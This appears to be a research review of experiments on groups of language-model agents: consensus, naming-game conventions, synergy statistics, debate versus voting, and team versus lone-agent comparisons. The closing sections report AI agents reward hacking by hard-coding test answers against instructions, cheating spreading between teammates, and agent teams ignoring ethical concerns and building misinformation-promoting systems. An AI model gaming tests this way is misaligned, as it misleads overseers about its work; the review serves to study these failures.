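A gain measured with one neighbour doesn't predict how a group will behave. Yang ran six-agent discussions in ordinary language, and the two models with the lowest gains, Claude and GPT, came close to consensus. DeepSeek, which had the highest gain, stayed divided, as did Gemini and Qwen. This split was predicted by a separate measure, how far one agent moved towards a group that argued in ordinary language, which was about 0.2 for Claude and GPT and at most 0.01 for the other three. Across 16 models,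 those that moved further towards the group tended to finish with a smaller spread of opinions (a correlation of −0.70). An investigator should therefore measure coupling with the same kind of messages and number of peers as the team has.

### Where does a group's opinion end up?

Yang's proposed validity diagnostic varies the opinions the agents start with. If the agents average their views, a group that starts higher should also finish higher. If the base model already favours a particular answer, every group should finish near that answer. Yang writes the group's final average as

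m* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp

where m₀ is the group's starting average, p is the model's own answer, and κ measures how strongly that answer prevails. Plotting final averages against starting ones gives a line with slope 1 − κ. A slope near 1 with no overall shift counts as genuine averaging, and a slope near 0 means that the model's answer has taken over.

Groups of Claude agents averaged on debatable claims, such as claims about remote work. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the slope was −0.07, and the groups finished 46.2 points below their starting average. The formula predicts a drop of about 46, because Claude's own answer was about 2 and the starting averages were centred on 48.

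That answer is close to the bottom of the scale, which might have affected the result. Yang therefore also asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water (about 71). Qwen groups reached that value whether they started at 15 or 90, so their slope was 0. DeepSeek and Gemini groups had slopes of 1.01. A shared model can evidently determine a discussion's outcome, but how far it does so depends on the model and the question.

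Agents that ignore one another and keep their opinions also produce a slope of 1 and no shift, so the diagnostic can establish averaging only if the spread of opinions shrinks too.

A slope near 0 also doesn't show that agents had no influence on one another. In Yang's model, the group moves a fraction κ = η/(1 − γ) of the way towards the model's own answer, where η is the weight each agent gives to that answer, γ is the weight it gives to its neighbours, and the rest goes to its starting opinion. If η is 0.2 and agents ignore their neighbours, the group moves 20% of the way. If they give their neighbours a weight of 0.6, it moves 50% of the way, because the neighbours are moving in the same direction.

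Dhayalkar's groups of 12 agents show how much the base model can matter. The agents discussed claims for eight rounds while connected in a ring, a star or some other pattern. On false claims, changing the pattern moved a model's final average confidence by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The pattern of contact therefore mattered little, but contact itself may still have mattered, because every pattern allowed some.

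### How conventions form, and the data-leakage objection

These tests mostly measure how an agent responds to messages the researchers chose. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), the agents generated the messages themselves, in a naming game with populations of 24 copies of a model and ten possible names. Both players gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five games. For three of the four models, the populations settled on one name within about 15 rounds.

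The winning name varied between runs, but some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose between Q and M almost evenly in its first and second games, but chose M 56.3% of the time in its third. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8% of cases, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next in only 45.1%. This asymmetry is a property of the base model, but it affects the outcome only after the agents have played some games.

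After a population had agreed on one name, the researchers also added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. But some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any such agents, so for that model a reversal is evidence of the added agents' influence only when compared with a run without them.

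Barrie and Törnberg object that such results are "observationally equivalent to data leakage" from training. They also argue that the code itself favours convergence, because it trims an agent's list of words to the last one that matched. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is standard in the naming game. When the researchers asked the models how many opponents they faced, every reply described a single player, which makes it less likely that the models were following a remembered script about populations.

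The reply accepts that contamination is a real problem. When the same researchers informally tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, most models' answers gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by a game that the model had certainly never seen, and they suggest examining the model's internal workings.

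Even if the agents learned their strategy from papers in their training data, each still responds to what its partner played. Data leakage could explain their agreement without that influence only if the training data also determined which word would win, but populations of the same model settled on different words in different runs.

### When a larger group reaches the opposite outcome

Flint and colleagues removed much of the remaining uncertainty by keeping the model and task fixed and changing only the number of agents. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five games. They checked that simulations using these probabilities matched real model runs, then simulated populations too large to run directly.

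Llama on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", and so did groups of up to five agents. Groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For the pair "White" and "African", GPT-4o had no initial preference, but its populations became more likely to settle on "African" as they grew:

| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

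NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, says the outcomes are opposite "for no other reason than that one group is bigger".

This happens because luck matters less in large groups. In a small group, whichever word wins the first few games can spread to everyone before the model's later tendencies have much effect. In a large group, early wins for the two words roughly cancel out, so even a slight tendency to favour one word after certain histories of play decides the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

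Shared weights alone cannot explain the reversal, because the weights were the same at every group size. Adding isolated copies cannot explain it either, because that only makes the majority more likely to choose the option each copy already favors. For example, if each copy picks "straight" with probability 0.6, a majority picks it in 68% of groups of five and 85% of groups of 25.

Shared bias can't explain the GPT result either. Flint and colleagues counted a model as neutral only if its first choices were within about 0.7 percentage points of an even split. If 1,000 isolated copies each had a 50.7% chance of choosing a particular word, a majority would choose that word only about two thirds of the time, and the copies would still be almost evenly divided.

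The weights still influence the outcome. For the pair "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those of GPT and Llama settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies. An agent's history depends on its contact with other agents, and its base model determines how it responds to that history.

None of this requires a group goal. Flint and colleagues describe large populations with the equation

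dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with history i will have history k after playing one with history j. The equation contains the agents' habits and their meetings, with no term for an aim of the population, yet it correctly predicts where large populations end up.

It also explains why a population can return to its convention after a disturbance, which might look like persistent pursuit of a goal. A consensus is stable if small departures from it die out. When Llama agents had to choose between "less" and "more", a consensus on either word was unstable, and large populations never settled.

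A better test for a group goal would change the payoffs after a population had agreed on a word, so that mismatches earned points and matches lost them. Agents that cared only about their own scores should abandon the convention once they knew of the change. If they kept it and lost points, they might have a group goal, or just a habit of repeating a familiar word. The researchers could check for the habit by giving an isolated copy of an agent the same history and the new payoffs.

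## Statistical tests for structure in the group as a whole

Changing one agent's message can show whether that agent influences another. Some researchers instead search records of the team's behaviour, without intervening, for synergy, which is information that several agents' states provide together but not individually. Synergy looks promising for telling a team from a set of copies, because ten copies that always do the same thing provide no more information together than one does alone.

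### Redundancy and synergy

Suppose two agents each set a switch to 0 or 1 at random, and a light comes on if the switches differ. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | off |

Someone who sees only one switch still gives the light a 50% chance of being on, while someone who sees both knows whether it is on. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, measured here in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). Each switch alone gives 0 bits about the light, and the pair gives 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

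Now suppose the agents are copies that always make the same random choice, and the light comes on when they choose 1. Each switch alone gives 1 bit about the light, and the pair still gives only 1. This information is redundant because an observer could get it from either agent. Adding the two figures would count the same bit twice, as *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) points out.

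Most cases are mixed. Partial information decomposition divides what two agents' states, X₁ and X₂, reveal about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergy

Agent 1's own information, I(X₁; Y), is the redundancy plus agent 1's unique part, and the same goes for agent 2. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts themselves, usually redundancy. The synergy then follows:

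synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundancy

A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual figures. This correctly gives 1 bit of synergy for the exclusive-or light and 0 for the copies. However, definitions can disagree. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through a light that comes on only if both switches are at 1. The method they use there gives 0.31 bits of synergy, while the common definition gives 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.50 bits.

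Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if its parts hold synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They add that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. If copies of a model behaved like clones, finding synergy would therefore be evidence that a shared base model does not fully explain a team's apparent unity.

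### Ten agents and a hidden number

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* reports the main experiment of this kind. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not send messages or see one another's guesses, and they did not know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

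Agents that all guess the same number will usually fail. If the target is 55 and ten agents all guess 5, their total of 50 is too low. If they all then guess 6, their total of 60 is too high, and the group can alternate between the two forever. To reach 55, some agents have to guess 5 while others guess 6. Randomness alone can also produce this split. In 7,150 preliminary runs, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

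The main experiment had 200 runs in each of three conditions, all at temperature 1. The plain prompt told agents to help their group reach the number and to search by guessing the middle of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The "theory of mind" prompt kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess and to complement them.

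For each round t, Riedl recorded how far each agent k was from an equal share of the target (Xₖ,ₜ) and how far the group's total was from the target (Vₜ), and reduced both to "high" or "low". The first test, called the practical criterion, is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

S is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' separate predictions do when added up. The second test, called emergence capacity, takes each pair of agents and computes the synergy in their current guesses about their next two guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs. A third test uses triplets:

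I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

G₃ = I₃ − the information from the best pair among the three

I₃ measures how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error, and G₃ measures how much the third agent adds.

### Two ways to shuffle the data

Estimates of mutual information from short records tend to come out too high, even when the data are random. Riedl therefore compared each run with shuffled versions of itself. Here are invented guesses by three agents over four rounds, with the kinds of shuffle that the paper describes:

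| Round | Real guesses | Identities shuffled | Agents shifted separately | Rounds moved in blocks of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 5, 2 | 2, 9, 5 | 9, 4, 1 | 9, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 8, 4, 1 | 8, 1, 4 | 8, 5, 2 | 8, 5, 1 |
| 3 | 9, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 9 | 9, 5, 1 | 9, 5, 2 |
| 4 | 8, 5, 1 | 1, 8, 5 | 8, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 1 |

The identity shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents. The totals and the feedback stay the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role, such as guessing high. If the real run scores no higher than the shuffled data, interchangeable agents could have produced the result, for example by all raising and lowering their guesses in response to the feedback.

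The paper describes the time shuffle in two different ways. In the main text, it preserves each agent's own dynamics and disrupts the alignment between agents, as in the fourth column. That would rule out the explanation that each agent follows its own rhythm regardless of the others. In the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds and keeps all the agents together, as in the last column. This controls for short records and for fixed differences between agents, but it also breaks up each agent's sequence of guesses. With blocks of two rounds, only about half of the round-to-round steps stay intact, so a real run could beat this shuffle simply because each agent tends to continue what it was doing.

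### What the tests found

Groups scored above their shuffled versions on the practical criterion in all three conditions, with p-values of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (plain), 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ (persona) and 0.02 (theory of mind). The pairwise test found significant synergy in about 32% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and 18% with theory of mind.

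The theory-of-mind groups stood out on a different measure, how well triplets' guesses predicted the group's next error. Riedl and Rosas report that the guesses were predictive in that condition (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴), while in the other two the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The prompt thus clearly made the group's error more predictable. The project page for *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* credits the prompt with strong "emergence capacity", but that is the name of the pairwise test, on which this condition had the fewest significant runs.

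The evidence for structure beyond pairs is less consistent. The original paper found that triplets held significantly more information than their best pair in about 20% of runs. This extra information was lower with theory of mind than in the plain condition (p = 0.036), and the two persona conditions did not differ. The later summary by Riedl and Rosas reports synergy in pairs but not in triplets.

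The prompts changed the groups' statistics, but success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl found that success was more likely when synergy and redundancy were both high (p = 0.014), although neither predicted success alone. An analysis of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

A group can also be predictable because it is stuck. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents solved the task in only about 10% of runs and mostly alternated between guessing too high and too low. Yet 15.8% of them had significant I₃, compared with 2% of the GPT-4.1 groups, because the current guesses in a regular oscillation predict the next error. Significant G₃, which requires a third agent to add information, appeared in 2.6% of the Llama groups and 20% of the GPT-4.1 groups. So high I₃ by itself is poor evidence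 that agents are coordinating.

### What the pooled tests rest on

About 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 runs had a p-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion, less than the 5% expected if there were no synergy. But when Riedl combined the p-values of all the runs by Fisher's method, the overall p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both figures can be correct. Fisher's method combines p-values by multiplying them, so many weak results in the same direction can add up to a strong one. If all 600 runs had a p-value of exactly 0.25, none would be significant, but the pooled p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷. Groups with similar shares of significant runs can also have very different pooled p-values. The share for the Llama 3.1 8B groups was 3.3%, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but their pooled p-value was 1.

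The method is legitimate, and a small effect spread over hundreds of runs may be real. But a pooled p-value can't identify which groups have the effect, and it would be a mistake to read 10⁻¹⁶ as strong synergy in a typical group. After Riedl removed linear time trends, the median excess over the shuffled data was 0.073 bits. (There is also a technical trap. A run that beats all of its 200 shuffles has to count as 1/201, because a single p-value of zero would make the pooled result zero whatever the other 599 runs showed.)

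Pooling also magnifies any flaw that the shuffles share. If shuffling destroys something harmless that every real run contains, the test will be slightly biased towards finding synergy in every run. One such feature may be behaviour that changes over time. Agents that search by halving a range make large moves early and small ones later, and shuffling the rounds mixes the two. The title of *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same concern about trained agents.

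The pairwise result is stronger on this point, because 32% of individual runs is far above 5%. Its weakness is what the measure counts as synergy.

### Synergy without contact

Two agents that don't interact can score well on the pairwise test. In the first row below, each agent independently keeps its last choice with probability 0.9, and the outcome is the pair's next two choices. In the second row, each agent independently reads a common signal with 90% accuracy, and the outcome is the signal. All figures are in bits.

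| Unconnected agents | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Noisy common signal | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the agents' information does not overlap, since each predicts only its own next choice. But the common definition counts the smaller of two equal figures as redundancy, and the formula adds the same amount to synergy. The other definition that Riedl used gives identical numbers. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the common definition can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. The original paper treats this definition as the conservative choice because it overestimates redundancy. For two agents it is not conservative, because the formula adds redundancy, so any overestimate raises the synergy by the same amount.

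Shifting each agent separately would control for the first row because it keeps each agent's habits intact, but moving blocks of rounds would not fully control for it. The Qwen3 results fit this concern. Agents running on Qwen3 kept getting stuck in their reasoning, so Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. Of the four additional models, Qwen3 then had by far the strongest results on pairwise synergy, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁰ in every condition, but no significant I₃ in the pooled test. The instruction may have created the kind of persistence that falsely registers as synergy on this measure, although Qwen3 could differ from the other models for other reasons.

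The second row corresponds to the game's feedback. All ten agents hear "too high" or "too low" at the same moment, which is a common cause of their next guesses. This feedback can also make the practical criterion positive, even when the agents have no roles and pay no attention to one another. Suppose three such agents each move in the direction the feedback calls for with probability 0.6, and the group's error is high or low depending on where most of them end up. The group's error then gives 0.064 bits of information about the next error, and each agent's choice gives 0.017, so S is about 0.064 − 3 × 0.017, or 0.013.

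The feedback depends on the total of everyone's guesses, so it isn't purely a common cause. An agent that guesses higher can change the feedback from "too low" to "too high", which changes what the other nine do next. This couples the agents through the game, but the coupling would exist even if every agent believed it was playing alone.

Riedl has a control aimed at this problem, a simulated group of naive agents that search by halving the range. The test then looks only at how real agents deviate from these naive ones. With the guesses sorted into three levels instead of two, the pairwise test gave these p-values:

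| Correction | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove linear time trends | 0.0004 | 0.0000032 | 0.991 |
| Subtract naive agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two corrections give opposite results. Riedl prefers the second because it isolates synergy that independent responses to feedback can't explain, and attributes the 0.991 to the low power of the three-level test. A separate analysis of only the first ten rounds also favoured only the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.028). This is a reasonable case for some real complementarity in that condition, but a much weaker one than the headline p-values suggest. The 0.025 would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three conditions, and the plain and persona groups fail the control that matters most here.

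A better control would use ten isolated copies of the model itself, with the same prompts as the real team. Each copy would receive the feedback recorded from a real run, regardless of what it guessed. If the real team showed more synergy than the copies, the excess would be hard to attribute to a common cause.

### The prompt as a common cause

Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the study shows that they caused the differences between the conditions. Riedl and Rosas accordingly place it on the "identify causally" rung of a ladder of evidence. But every theory-of-mind agent was instructed to consider what roles others might be playing and to complement them, so it is not surprising that these agents took on more distinct roles. The goal also came from the prompt. As Abrahamsson and colleagues note, the agents were asked to help the group reach a target.

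All ten members of a team also ran on the same model. They still differed, even with otherwise identical prompts, presumably because chance gave them different early guesses and each agent saw its own past guesses in its prompt. Copies of a model can therefore do more than duplicate each other once they have separate histories. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, but never mixed models within a team. The pairwise test was significant for all four when pooled, and the practical criterion for only two (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3). This shows that the result doesn't depend on GPT-4.1, but it can't separate the team's contribution from that of shared weights.

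### What an orchestrator would do to the score

None of Riedl's conditions had an orchestrator, but an orchestrator could easily produce synergy. In the two-switch example, imagine that an orchestrator decides each round whether the light should be on, with equal probability. It tosses a coin to choose agent 1's setting, then orders agent 2 to match or differ as needed. Either switch alone gives no information about the orchestrator's decision, but the two together determine it. The agents therefore have 1 bit of synergy about a goal set entirely by the orchestrator.

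In the guessing game, too, an orchestrator that knew the target could split it into ten random shares that add up to it exactly, with each share carrying little information about the target on its own. Shuffling the agents' identities would not detect the orchestrator, since it could give each agent a lasting role. In general, an orchestrator that divides work well should make its workers complementary, so a high synergy score is not evidence against central control.

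An investigator with access to the orchestrator's messages could hold them fixed and measure the synergy that remains. In the switch example, none would remain, because each agent just sets its switch as ordered. If the agents also adjusted to one another in ways their orders didn't dictate, some synergy would remain.

No study from 2026 appears to have run this test. Riedl and Rosas discuss the same GPT-4.1 runs and add useful reporting rules, including that researchers should show that synergy comes from interaction and not from "shared experimental cues". They also warn that synergy in observed data doesn't justify causal conclusions. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends information decomposition from numbers to text, with applications to persuasion and argument, which could help with teams whose orchestrators give orders in ordinary language. *High Volatility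 and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) addresses a different question, how models compare with people.

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026), the closest work with a named coordinator, measures communication networks. It recorded the messages and file activity of coding agents in 1,902 runs, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some teams, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, and the other agents' prompts did not mention this. Naming a coordinator did not create a communication hub or reliably improve success. In eight-agent teams on one task, the four agents who had received no part of the specification communicated most, sending 62% of all messages, probably because they had to ask the others for everything.

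This tests the effect of a job title, and an orchestrator with real authority might have had a larger effect. Destefanis and Aste also found that repeating that task with an identical configuration gave incompatible estimates of how messaging grows with team size. Comparing synergy with and without an orchestrator would therefore require many runs of each, and some repeated batches to measure how much the score varies under the same configuration.

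## Experiments comparing a team with the same model working alone

Researchers can test what a team adds by giving its task to a single copy of its base model. If the copy does the same thing alone, the model is enough to explain the team's behaviour, however united the team looks. Researchers have made this comparison for accuracy, ethical conduct and cheating, with quite different results.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

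A team gets more attempts at a task than one copy does. Suppose a copy answers correctly with probability 0.7. If five copies answer without contact and the majority wins, they are right about 84% of the time. A team of five that talks first and scores 80% therefore beats the lone copy but does worse than five copies that never met. (Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so the real gain from voting is usually smaller.)

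*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates having more agents, more samples and more thinking, which usually come together in a team whose agents communicate. A gain can be credited to communication only if the team beats isolated copies of the model that used at least as much computation. A gain from communication can be ruled out if isolated copies do as well with the same computation or less. In an audit of nine published studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a repeated-sampling baseline, but 53 of those advantages disappeared against that baseline. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teams help in general.

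Extra reasoning can affect results as much as extra samples. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents match or beat teams on multi-step questions when both get the same budget of reasoning tokens. The researchers could match only the requested budgets, because the models' reported token use was unreliable.

Different controls remove different explanations:

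| Compare the team with | Explanation removed |
|---|---|
| One copy answering once | The weights alone |
| A vote among isolated copies | Several attempts |
| Isolated copies revising their own answers | Rethinking |
| Copies reading messages about other problems | Longer prompts |

### Debate or vote

In Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, read one another's answers, and revised their own. The researchers compared the final vote with a vote on the answers that the copies gave before any debate. These are the average accuracies:

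| Model | Lone copy | Vote before debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

With both Qwen and Llama, two rounds of debate beat a single copy of the model, but taking the most common first answer did better than debate. Teams with a central agent that combined the answers in each round did worse than a single copy, averaging 66–67% with Qwen and 57–61% with Llama.

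Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an agent's beliefs are counts, one for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. It then adds one to the count of every answer it reads, including its own. Suppose five copies each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five pick the right answer, which changes the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 0.6. Four right answers would raise it to 0.7 and two would lower it to 0.5, but the expected probability after the round is still 0.6.

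This works for any numbers. If an agent's counts add up to S, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads n answers from agents whose average belief is also p, then

expected new belief = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. In this model, debate can change an agent's answers but can't make them more accurate on average.

Debate can still make the majority vote less accurate, because it makes the copies' answers more alike. If five independent copies are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered in isolation.

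In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. Arithmetic with Qwen looks like an exception. A lone copy scored 81% and the vote before debate scored 99%, but the vote after three rounds scored only 67%. If five agents vote correctly on 67% of questions, their average accuracy can be at most about 80%, and only if two of the five are right on every question the team misses. The debate therefore probably made the copies worse at arithmetic, whereas under the theory's martingale model their expected accuracy would not change.

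Voting stayed close to debate in some harder tests. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate scored 94.0%. When the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, debate did slightly better on medical questions, scoring 84.2% at best against 82.4% for voting.

### When debate adds something

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that agents only count answers. An agent that found correct arguments more convincing than incorrect ones would tend to move towards the correct answer. To show how much this could help, Choi and colleagues locked each agent's answer once it was correct. This raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%, but the method requires already knowing the correct answers.

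Other researchers have looked for more practical ways to break the symmetry. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the correct answer tends to rise if agents weight answers by a confidence score that tracks correctness, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar effect from training models to debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory by Hu and colleagues, in which one answer strongly consistent with the truth makes correct answers more likely in the next round. The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about what an agent does with an argument.

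In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by changing only the messages from peers, while keeping the question, the agent's first answer and the candidate answers fixed. In one test, they removed every stated answer from a correct and an incorrect argument of equal length. The correct argument moved agents further towards the right answer than the incorrect one did, with both models and on both benchmarks, so these agents were not just counting how many peers backed each answer.

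It is less clear whether this is enough to beat voting. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from debate with Qwen2.5 3B. With Qwen3 4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote over 20 isolated answers. Most of that difference came from one set of 60 questions about moral disputes, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate's average advantage was 0.8 points.

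Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used the stricter controls in the table above. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B answered 1,017 difficult arithmetic problems and then revised their answers twice:

| What the copies read | Agreement | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own answers | 73.0% | 61.0% |
| Reasoning about other problems | 71.4% | 63.2% |
| One another's reasoning | 83.5% | 58.8% |

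The debating team was more than twice as accurate as a single first answer, which was right 25.6% of the time, but the isolated copies improved just as much by revising alone. Comparing the team only with a first answer would therefore wrongly credit the gain to teamwork. As in the same researchers' study of Fermi problems, contact between the copies increased agreement but not accuracy. But with Ministral 3 8B, debate lowered agreement from 55.2% to 42.3% and accuracy from 48.3% to 20.7%.

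When all the agents see the same evidence, messages can't give them new information about the answer, though they may help the agents use what they have. A fairer test of teamwork gives each agent different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built puzzles in which all five agents saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each agent also saw two of six private clues that favoured the right candidate. A single copy of Llama 3.1 8B that saw all the clues chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

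| Agents with partial clues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote over 30 isolated answers | 1.0% |
| Debate with about the same computation | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages from other puzzles | 24.8% |
| Random guess among four candidates | 25.0% |

Debate beat the isolated copies by 17 points, which looks like successful cooperation until one sees that irrelevant messages did better. When all four peers named the wrong candidate, an agent abandoned that candidate only 4.4% of the time in real debate, but 63% of the time if it read irrelevant messages instead. The irrelevant messages probably helped by disturbing an answer that the copies would otherwise have shared. (They also used 48% more tokens, so the last comparison is not exact.)

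### More effective and less ethical

Accuracy reveals little about a team's own aims, because everyone involved wants the right answer. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used twelve tasks in which a client's goal conflicts with ethical standards. In ten, an AI consultancy wrote business proposals for scenarios based on cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies. In one of these, a bank wanted higher profits from customers who often paid late fees. In the other two tasks, an AI software team built a news recommender, which could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a policy for treating sepsis, which could save money by missing cases.

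Graders scored the proposals for business value and adherence to Anthropic's published standards for Claude. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of recommended articles that were misinformation. The researchers told the lone consultant to simulate a discussion among the same roles the team had, so the list of roles alone cannot explain the difference.

This table shows the team's score minus the lone agent's, on scales from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude:

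| Tasks | Effectiveness, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis policy | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Lone agents refused more often than teams, and refusals scored high on ethics. Leaving out refusals reduced the consultancy ethics gap between lone agents and teams using Opus 4.1 from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, so about 78% of it remained. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for lone agents' proposals.

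Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to divided tasks and failed coordination. An agent asked only for financial projections tended not to consider who might be harmed, while an agent given the whole problem always did. Some consultancy agents raised ethical concerns, but other agents ignored the concerns and later stopped emailing those who had raised them. In the software team, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

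In one run of the news task, one agent's documentation listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but another agent's ranking code put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. As a result, 88% of the top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a lone agent's system.

Both conditions used the same weights, so the model alone cannot explain these gaps. The gaps still varied by model. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same on the news task, while the GPT models in the study showed no consistent gap. A team's behaviour thus depends on the combination of its base model and how it is organised.

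This is not evidence for a collective goal, because the prompts supplied the business goal and the teams mostly lost sight of a constraint on it. They even wrote documentation and ranking code with opposite aims. An observer who saw only the recommendations might have inferred that the team wanted to spread misinformation, when its members had only failed to notice a contradiction.

The comparison doesn't rule out an orchestrator, either. A project manager divided the software tasks. The researchers also tried 90 consultancies, including flat ones, and found that structure made little difference. But in every consultancy a communication director wrote the final proposal, so even the flat ones had one agent in charge of the output.

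Another useful experiment would give isolated copies of the model the same sub-tasks and have a script assemble their work. If the result were as unethical as the team's, the division of labour would be enough to explain the gap between the team and the single model, without any contact between the agents.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. Its 17 preregistered experiments used programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. They could also cheat, against instructions, by making their code pass the test, for example by checking for its input and returning the expected wrong answer.

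Copies of gpt-5.6-luna working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. No agent had yet seen another's work, so influence between agents can't explain the difference. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Because the sentence was a common cause of the agents' cheating, 7% is the wrong baseline for most of the team results.

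In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate teammates' influence, because some problems probably led to more cheating than others.

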